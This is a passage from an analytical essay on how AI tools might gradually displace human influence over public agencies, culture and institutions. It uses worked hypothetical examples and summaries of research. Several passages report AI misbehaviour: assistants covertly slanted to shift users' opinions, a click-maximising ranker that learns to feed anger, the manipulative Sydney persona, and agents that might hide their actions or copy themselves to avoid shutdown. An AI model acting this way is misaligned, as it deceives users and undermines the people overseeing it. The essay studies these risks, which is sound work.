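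By the fourth year, an audit has shown that the forecasts are more accurate than the caseworkers. The ministry now requires a written justification for each override, which takes three hours. A caseworker who overrides one forecast in ten spends 60 hours a year on paperwork and falls behind colleagues who override none, so caseworkers follow the program's recommendation in nearly every case. The minister could drop the rule with a signature, though this would lead to more errors and some bad press. The caseworkers could also force a change, because a strike by all 2,000 would stop the whole system. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance, which here would still be effective and require little sacrifice.

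If nobody resists, the agency stops replacing caseworkers who leave. In the eighth year, a policy unit of twelve people uses the program to help draft the eligibility rules and proposes refusing benefits to anyone with at least a 60% chance of returning to work. The minister chooses from three versions of the draft, but the unit has already made most of the important decisions. The minister could demand a different criterion, such as the hardship a refusal would cause, but that would delay the rules by a month and start a quarrel with the finance ministry. Parliament could reject the rules, but it has no staff who could write better ones.

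An opposition party wins the election in the fifteenth year after promising that people will decide every claim. Only 300 caseworkers remain, enough to judge 60,000 applications a year without the program. Hiring another 1,700 and training them for two years at €50,000 a year each would cost €170 million before they decided any cases. During that time, 340,000 applicants a year would have to wait or accept the program's decision. The new minister could pay for this, but instead raises the 60% threshold to 70%, which takes an afternoon and has no administrative cost. One number now governs 400,000 decisions a year, and hardly anyone would notice if the remaining caseworkers went on strike, so the elected government controls disability benefits more tightly than any of its predecessors.

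In the twentieth year the government wants to raise the threshold again. Its lenders' forecasting programs correctly predict that higher spending will make the debt slightly riskier, so the lenders ask for another half a percentage point of interest. On the €30 billion the country has to borrow that year, this adds €150 million in interest in the first year, on top of the benefits themselves. The minister can still choose to raise the threshold despite the added expense. Voters who want human caseworkers back would have to accept higher taxes and a two-year wait, and the government would first need to find enough people who remember how to judge a claim and can teach others.

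## How prediction and generation tools reshape culture

Voters who want human caseworkers back have grown up in a culture that values being heard by another person. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and note that it both shapes and reflects what people want. If AI tools changed that culture, voters might stop asking for human caseworkers without any minister having to refuse the request.

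### Ideas that need living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues borrow their view of culture from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs spread when people copy them, and they compete for people to copy them. Some, such as recipes, craft skills and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread as parasites do, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them, which limits the harm they can do, because a community with ruinous customs tends to lose out to its neighbours and the customs disappear with it. This protection is weak, and many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries because they also brought some benefit to the people who held them.

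A small model with invented numbers shows what drafting tools might do to this limit. Suppose an idea destroys a share $h$ of each believer's capacity to work and to talk to others. An unharmed believer would win over $b$ people a year, a harmed one wins over $b(1-h)$, and believers die or drop out at a rate of $d+kh$. The idea spreads only if

$$b(1-h)>d+kh.$$

If $b=0.3$, $d=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, the idea must destroy less than 25% of its believers' capacity. If a tool writes the believers' letters and posts, so that an exhausted believer recruits as many people as a healthy one, the left side becomes $b$ and the limit rises to 40%. There is still a limit because the tool is not a believer, and the idea still loses its human believers. The worst cultural scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, an ideology so destructive that only AI systems keep it alive, requires AI that takes part in culture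 on its own.

Speed is a bigger problem for a culture that uses only goal-free tools. A campaign can generate a thousand versions of a slogan, try them on the public and keep the one that spreads fastest. The campaign supplies the aim, and the cycle takes days, whereas competition between communities takes generations. People are also slow to learn to resist harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it took decades of painful experience to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media.

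### Inside a content ranker

People choose what to copy from what they see, and much of what they see depends on a ranker, the software that orders a feed. In the simplest kind, a model predicts the chance that a particular reader will click on each article, and a few lines of fixed code sort the articles from highest chance to lowest. If developers train the model only to match records of past clicks, it can satisfy consequence invariance. The ranker then has the same structure as the bank's composite system, with articles in place of loans. The company that runs the feed wants clicks because it sells advertising, and it has written that aim into the sorting rule.

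The table gives made-up forecasts for one reader.

| Article | Chance of a click | Chance of being glad, if clicked | Chance of a click the reader is glad of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Flood warning | 6% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Council budget | 4% | 70% | 2.8% |

Sorting by clicks puts the quarrel first and the budget last. If the items are sorted by the final column instead, the flood warning moves to first place and the quarrel drops to last. An honest predictor can supply either set of forecasts, and switching between them requires changing one line of code.

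The sorting rule also affects what people write. Suppose writers divide next month's work between articles about quarrels and articles about budgets in proportion to the clicks each kind earned this month. If each quarrel article gets three times as many clicks as a budget article, the ratio of quarrel articles to budget articles triples every month. Starting from one to nine, the two are equal after two months, and after four months there are nine quarrel articles for every budget article. Real feeds would probably shift toward quarrels faster, since an article at the top gets extra clicks just for its position.

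A ranker trained by reinforcement on what users do later has a goal, unlike one that only sorts articles by the clicks it predicts for today. For example, a reader might click on six gardening articles a day if the feed offers gardening, and on five political quarrels if it offers those. After a week of quarrels, however, the reader is angrier and clicks on ten a day. The ranker that sorts by today's predicted clicks keeps showing gardening and gets 180 clicks in thirty days. A ranker rewarded for the month's total learns to show quarrels, which bring 265 clicks, 35 in the first week and 230 in the rest of the month.

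The distinction protects readers less than it might seem to. A company can test several sorting rules and choose the one that keeps people reading longest, just as a bank can test versions of its lending code. The resulting feed may be the same. Kulveit and colleagues mention such testing as one way content has already become more addictive.

### Tools that suggest the next sentence

Drafting tools reach people while they are still working out what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. People with the assistant wrote more in favour of that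 side than people who wrote alone, and their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned that way.

The researchers called this "latent persuasion" and warned that a model might acquire its opinions by accident. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, their model's suggestions started to follow the writer, so they kept it opinionated by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A plain text predictor's suggestions would therefore probably follow a writer who has a firm view, and have more influence on one who hasn't written anything yet.

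Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the idea again with newer models and 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. In the second, people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their views. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to the shift in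 their attitudes.

A writing tool with no secret instructions to favour one side still has to suggest some next sentence, and it cannot suggest every reasonable one. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compares this to the way news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. Its participants' thoughts became anchored to the framing in a suggestion, which affected the ideas they pursued next. The study does not strictly establish cause, and its strongest implications concern tools that favour particular opinions. But a tool could be accurate in every sentence and still make one framing of fracking, such as its effect on energy bills, the usual starting point.

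### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those experiments measured attitudes minutes after a task on the same topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed people for much longer. The study gave 3,160 participants either an ordinary chatbot or one that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever it came up. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

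Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views on policy about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion on that scale outside studies, which the conclusion of Velez and colleagues would help explain.

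An unintended slant should normally be weaker than a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind, so 1 point in eight weeks is a reasonable rough ceiling for general-purpose chatbots. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that one biased model could sway a whole population. One point among a billion users is 10 million people, enough to decide a close vote. The covert chatbot pushed people on each side towards the other, so its effects would partly cancel out across a population, but a slant in a widely used tool would push everyone the same way.

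Nobody knows whether such effects build up. If each eight-week shift added to the last without fading, opinion would move by 6.5 points a year. If half of the accumulated shift faded every eight weeks, the total would never exceed 2 points. A slant may also persuade less when people notice it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. That result is in some tension with the failure of warnings about autocomplete, though arguing with a chatbot differs from finishing one's own sentence.

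The ceiling also does not apply when people ask for advice on the matter itself. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics and their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged. The advice may be sound for each household, but if ten million households each cut $100 a month in response, shops would lose a billion dollars of monthly sales without anyone intending it.

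### Why texts grow alike

When AI tools lean the same way, the work people make with them also becomes more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes studies in which judges tended to rate stories written with AI as more creative, although the stories resembled one another more. When Moon, Green and Kushlev compared human essays with essays by the language model GPT-4, the human essays added two to eight times as much to the variety of ideas in the collection. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that collections of AI text gain new content more slowly than human collections, even with prompts for variety.

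Some of this sameness may come from training that gives a model something like a goal. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned on human feedback. It reports that writing with the tuned model made different people's essays more similar. Rewarding a model for pleasing its raters creates an incentive to give everyone the same safe answer, which training it only to predict text does not.

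In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at meaning as well as style. They asked 100 people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI model. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among those who had the model write much of their text. These people chose to rely heavily on the model, so they may already have cared less about the question.

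A second test in the same paper avoids that problem. The researchers took essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models made large changes that all moved the essays in a similar direction, into a region of meaning where no student's essay had been. This happened even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and the corrected version dropped the "perhaps".

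Using AI does not always make people's writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay about it. Graders preferred the essays of students who could use AI by 0.34 standard deviations, and those essays were no more alike than the others. Only 29% of the students who could use AI had asked ChatGPT to draft text, while 56% had asked it to explain something. All the students had also received an introductory reading on their subject, which probably made the essays somewhat alike already. The result still suggests that AI tools make culture more uniform mainly when they write the text.

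Competition between communities protects them less as they become more alike. Suppose ten towns each choose a way of raising children, and each way has a one in ten chance of failing. On average one town fails, whether the towns choose separately or all follow the same tool. If they choose separately, a failing town almost certainly has a successful neighbour to copy, since the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same advice, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten, and then none has a better example to copy.

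### Text that returns to the training data

The next generation of tools learns partly from text that the present generation helped to write. Someone publishes a draft written by a tool, and a developer later collects it with other web text as training data. This is compatible with consequence invariance, as is retraining on past loans.

Whether the loop distorts anything depends on how the tool chooses what to write. Let $p_t$ be the share of published text that takes the majority side of some question. A fraction $f$ of new text comes from the tool, and $u$ is the share of people's unaided writing on the majority side. Then

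$$p_{t+1}=(1-f)\,u+f\,g(p_t),$$

where $g(p_t)$ is the share of the tool's drafts that take the majority side. Suppose $u$ is 60% and the tool writes half of all new text. If it reproduces opinions in the proportions it found, published text stays at 60% forever. If it always writes the likeliest opinion, the figure jumps to 80%. A tool that only exaggerates, by squaring the odds from 60:40 to about 69:31, takes the figure to 75% over several rounds.

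None of these tools has a goal, and the one that always writes the most likely opinion may have perfectly calibrated probabilities. The problem arises because it gives each of a million users the single best draft. In this example, the people who write the unaided half never change their minds. If they moved even slightly towards what they read, $u$ would also rise, and the minority could keep shrinking.

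Kulveit and colleagues describe a real case of a pattern entering this loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive and occasionally manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, will now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mostly through people, who found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

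### Human demand and memetic capture

The Sydney case fits Davidson's reply to the cultural argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but expects people to stay in charge as long as they have the money, because they decide what to consume. Davidson predicts that people whom AI content exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others, including the next generation, will copy those who do well by choosing content that helps them. On this view, few people would adopt an ideology that favoured human death. Davidson does not consider the argument conclusive. It is stronger for tools without goals, because they buy and read nothing, which leaves people as the entire audience.

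Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, takes the opposite view. Memetic capture is a process in which AI agents gradually take over the ways that communities produce, select, pass on and dispute ideas, until culture no longer serves people and they cannot tell that this has happened. Since the definition requires agents, tools cannot cause memetic capture in the strict sense. Sahoo's three mechanisms still apply to them in part. Cheap drafts can put human writers out of work, though a person asks for each draft and decides to publish it. Rankers already do much of the selecting, on behalf of the companies that own them. (Sahoo claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and changed election results, but cites only a work from 2014 for this.)

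The remaining mechanism is that people talk ideas over with AI instead of with other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. All of them talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. Friends who disagree test each other's ideas, and some of that testing may disappear when people turn to an AI instead, even if the AI is honest.

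Davidson and Sahoo disagree most about whether demand can protect a culture that is changing what people demand. Sahoo argues that it cannot, because people judge a culture by preferences they got from it. The evidence is mixed. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants did not notice the suggestions were slanted. But the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment were more likely to say their essays were less creative and did not sound like them. People may notice changes in their prose more easily than changes in their opinions.

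Copying people who are doing well protects against harm best when the harm is quick, visible and uneven. If some families on a street lose their savings to a gambling app, their neighbors can see what happened and delete the app. But if everyone's writing becomes blander by the same amount, nobody stands out as a better example to copy. Consumers also don't always pay for the products they use. A free feed earns its money from advertisers, so its owner only has to satisfy readers enough to keep them looking.

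Culture can also change in ways nobody wanted even when each buyer gets the book they prefer. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* cites research showing that AI assistance shifts culturally distinct writing towards the styles that the model knows best. A thousand novelists who write in a regional style could each gain some readers by using a tool to smooth their prose, and each reader may prefer the smoother book. If all the novelists do this, the style disappears. Many of those readers might have paid a little extra to keep it, but no single purchase would have saved it.

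## Whether people would notice and reverse the process

The danger of a gradual loss of control depends heavily on whether people could still reverse it and whether they would try in time. Novelists could revive a lost regional style if someone had kept the old books. Similarly, a ministry could recover its own judgement if a few people still knew how to judge a claim and the public would wait while they taught the others.

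### When a loss of influence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to regain what they have lost. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain influence. In the fifteenth year of the benefits agency example, caseworkers had almost no influence over claims, but a government could have restored their influence by spending €170 million and waiting two years.

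The paper also warns against assuming that a long-lasting loss is permanent. An agency that has not recovered after thirty years may still recover later, so anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why recovery is impossible. That is hard to do for tools without goals, because people once learned to judge loans without AI and could presumably do it again. The more plausible danger is that repairing the loss would take so long that nobody starts.

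Reversing the process would require rebuilding institutions as well as skills. Caseworkers would need instructors to retrain them, tribunals that listen to reasons, and rules that a person can apply. If officials have spent twenty years writing rules for a program to apply, someone would have to simplify them first.

Other people's continued use of the tools is a third obstacle. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a standard model of technological lock-in to show how this works. If a share $n$ of people delegate their work to AI, each of them gets

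$$U_A(n)=\frac{P_A(n)}{C_A}+rn.$$

Here $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort they take, and $r$ measures the benefit of working the same way as everyone else. Quality falls as $n$ rises, because people miss errors and lose the ability to evaluate the results.

Suppose that the quality of delegated work falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as delegation spreads, that this work takes an effort of 0.8, and that $r$ is 0.3. Unaided work has a quality of 0.8, takes an effort of 1, and brings the same benefit from working like others.

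| Situation | Payoff per person |
|---|---|
| Everyone works unaided | 1.10 |
| One person starts to delegate | 1.125 |
| Everyone delegates | 0.925 |
| One person goes back | 0.80 |

Everyone gains when they switch to AI, but they all end up worse off. They could get back to 1.10 if they all switched back together, but anyone who switches back alone loses.

One large advantage of goal-free tools over agents is that they don't resist being switched off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can spot the danger in time, find the parts responsible, and stop them without causing something worse. A goal-free tool wouldn't hide what it was doing or copy itself to other machines, as an agent might, and it would give an honest answer if someone asked what would happen without it. Its output could even help people phase it out. The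 benefits agency could train new caseworkers on old claims and the program's forecasts, then switch the program off one office at a time.

But the absence of resistance does nothing for a bank that cannot lend without its program.

### Davidson's case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can deal with a gradual loss of control as it appears. They would have years to watch it happen, would come to understand it much better than anyone does today, and would have better AI to help them. If everyone were losing control, they would all have a strong reason to act. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Davidson concludes that most work on gradual loss of control can wait.

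The argument also relies on truthful AI warning the few people in charge early enough for them to agree on a response. Goal-free tools seem well suited to this because they are assumed to be honest and could also forecast whether a rival would keep an agreement.

However, a tool answers only the questions people ask it. The minister in charge of benefits might ask every year which threshold would save the most money, and get an excellent answer each time. It would be more useful to ask whether, in ten years, the agency could still decide claims without the program, but the budget process doesn't include that question and no official is responsible for asking it. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring every ministry to ask its tools the question each year and publish the answers.

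Someone must also be free to act on the answer. Defenders of the disempowerment thesis point out that presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead, and keep their positions by doing so. A prime minister who learned that people were losing control of the government might have to reform it drastically, relying on officials whose jobs the reform would eliminate. The tool's operator might also have rules against releasing advice that could destabilise the state.

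Another reply is that competition could push people to give up control. In one thought experiment, two teams of people and AI compete for a week, after which only the stronger survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing but requires that its people stay in charge. Defenders of the thesis expect the first team to win and its people to lose control. Sceptics answer that the second team's AI could compete just as hard while its people kept the final say over how to use what it won, and that this would put the team at very little disadvantage.

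This disagreement is largely about whether keeping control causes a one-time delay or slower growth every year. A company that loses one month to safety work, but otherwise grows at 5% a year like its rival, stays about 0.4% smaller than the rival. A company that grows at 3% a year because its people weigh every decision is half the rival's size after 36 years.

The sceptics' answer depends on an AI agent that can compete on people's behalf. A goal-free tool cannot do that, so people who want to weigh its advice have to spend time on every decision. In this respect at least, competition is a harder problem for a society that uses only tools.

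Davidson also describes a scenario in which warnings fail. About twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, and most people come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. They treat warnings as attacks on their status and ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI is less truthful. People who care about the truth start fewer AI companies and fall behind. The full scenario involves AI with its own preferences, but people could also avoid unwelcome answers from a goal-free tool by not asking for them.

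The process is also harder to notice because it is slow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Suppose the share of claims that caseworkers can judge correctly without help falls by one percentage point a year. A test with a three-point margin of error would miss the change from one year to the next but would easily show it over a decade, if someone had run the test at the start. This is a good reason not to take Davidson's advice to wait, because people can invent remedies later but cannot go back and measure how capable the caseworkers used to be.

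### Resistance

People may object to losing influence long before anyone measures the loss. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback in which lost influence leads to more lost influence. Jedlička argues that societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. The public's view of who is to blame can matter more than the facts. Voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand limits on it even if bad management was the cause.

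Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. In a more recent example, American screenwriters took action in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. Reingold (2026), in *A Subversive Message of Hope*, makes a similar complaint from within computer science, that people imagine machines changing radically while social arrangements stay the same, and then treat the result as inevitable.

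The critique is right about the omission, but its examples don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that we may overestimate our ability to correct mistakes because we descend from societies that survived theirs. People whose jobs depend on AI would also defend it.

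People probably resist tools less than they resist agents. Most of Jedlička's examples involve people who lost work or feared losing it, and tools that only advise leave many people employed. Jedlička also cites research showing that people push back when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. A lender who can reject any of a tool's recommendations has lost no formal freedom, and may welcome the time the tool saves.

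The critique's strongest argument against permanent loss is that countries differ. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one country keeps enough caseworkers who can judge a claim, its neighbours can hire them as teachers, so the skill is lost permanently only if every country loses it.

### Academic conferences under pressure

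Academic conferences offer some recent evidence of how institutions respond. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 after intense debate in its 99-member programme committee. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee feared that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

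Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. A paper counts as withdrawn if it has no video by the 16 November deadline.

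Submissions rose despite the limit. The two previous conferences received about 800 papers each, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. In early November, STOC's public list had 1,665. There might have been more without the limit, and the list predates the video deadline, so it doesn't show whether the video rule discouraged anyone. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. STOC's call for papers describes the policies as experiments and lets authors ask for exceptions.

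STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose how, and it did not try to limit how much of the research AI does. An author could learn to explain a proof that they could never have found. The rule protects people's understanding, which they need to judge what AI produces.

Some theorists want similar rules for hiring. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports that a group of faculty has urged departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand them. Fortnow broadly supports the guidelines but notes that people might evade other checks. Candidates will word statements about their AI use carefully once committees use them to judge applications, and AI already seems to write many recommendation letters.

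Other conferences have done less. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in the field. According to STOC's explanation, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, loosened its rules. For 2026, it had prohibited authors from using AI to generate text, but Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now do so if they disclose it. They say the change brings FAccT closer to its parent organisation's policy. The change shows that a community devoted to studying the harms of technology can drop a strict limit quickly, though it doesn't prove that the ban had failed.

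These cases support Jedlička's claim that institutions push back, and STOC did so without waiting for a disaster. But its committee was reacting to a flood of papers, which nobody could miss. When lenders slowly lose their skill while the bank's results stay good, there is no such obvious problem to react to. STOC can also attach conditions to a place on its programme, which researchers want. A small firm that wants a person to read its loan application has nothing similar to withhold from the bank.

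### Measuring human influence

If people are unlikely to notice the loss of control on their own, governments could try to measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises three research aims listed by Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the tipping points, and testing which remedies work.

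Some measurements already exist for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* tracked signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude over time. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs became markedly more common from June 2025. The data come from conversations that users had rated, so a change in who rates conversations could explain part of the increase. The data also cannot show whether an institution such as a ministry could still overrule its AI tools.

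*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for a person who takes advice from an AI system:

$$Dis_t=V^{\text{alone}}-\mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}].$$

The first term is what the person could have achieved without the adviser, and the second is what they can expect to achieve by behaving as they do now. Both are judged by the person's original goals. The loan officers judged 85% of loans correctly before they had a program, and their bank later decided 94.8% correctly with it, so by this measure they lost nothing and gained almost ten percentage points. The paper also considers how much a person can still achieve through their own choices, which fell from 85% to 75% for the loan officers. This drop is the better warning of lost control.

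An agency could directly measure how well its staff can still work without its program by having them decide some cases on their own. If the benefits agency chose 1% of its 400,000 claims at random, 20 caseworkers could handle them for about €1 million a year. This would also keep those caseworkers in practice. Some applicants would get worse decisions, so the agency should let them appeal.

Counting overrides would be easier but much less informative. A low number could mean that the program is excellent or that the staff have given up challenging it, and staff who had to meet a target for overrides could override a few trivial cases.

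A public agency can run such a test without losing customers to a rival. A bank that ran one alone would take on a cost that its competitors avoided, so regulators would have to require the test of every bank, as they already do with tests of whether banks could survive a recession.

### Limits on delegation in public decisions

The most obvious limit, requiring a person to approve each decision, would achieve little, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) helps explain why. It draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system proposes the options and frames the choice between them, managers can lose real authority while keeping formal authority. When the tool has no goals, much of the real authority goes to whoever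 wrote the question it was given.

A more useful rule would protect the stages before and after the signature. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) holds that delegation extends people's agency when they can shape its goals, connect the output to reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, take part in the work, and switch to an alternative if dependence becomes dangerous. For disability benefits, this could mean that parliament votes on the criterion, and that applicants can appeal to a caseworker who can overturn the program's decision without spending three hours on a form.

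If one applicant in ten appealed, the agency would need 200 caseworkers, which would cost about €10 million a year. It would also make some more mistakes, because the caseworkers are less accurate than the program on average. But a later government would still have 200 people who could judge claims and teach others. Some appeals would have to succeed, or the procedure would become what Sahoo calls legitimacy laundering.

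Such limits should survive competition fairly well in a benefits agency, since claimants cannot take their claims to a faster one. The pressure to drop the limits would come from the finance ministry. Limits on military decisions are much harder to keep, because a government that slows its own decisions has to worry about rivals that do not.

### Taxing AI use

A tax would affect private firms as well as the state. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers. At a 10% rate, a supplier would owe 10 cents per dollar of tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort it would request access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the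 first two methods reliable. Suppliers could also pass the tax on to their customers, some of whom would then stop using AI that was useful to them.

The tax would do almost nothing to discourage delegation. It applies only to final consumers, so a bank would pay nothing on the program that judges its loans. Even without that exemption, the tax would be far too small. If the program's forecast costs the bank 5 cents and having a loan officer read the file costs $30, the rate would have to be about 60,000% to make them equally expensive.

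The tax is more promising as a source of revenue. Governments would charge it where the customer is, so suppliers could not avoid it by moving their computers abroad. Companies could still avoid it by running freely available models on their own machines, and high taxes might persuade AI developers to move their headquarters. Powerful countries might also object, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, since a bloc the size of the European Union is harder to intimidate. A 10% tax on €100 million of AI use would raise €10 million, enough to pay for the 200 caseworkers who hear appeals.
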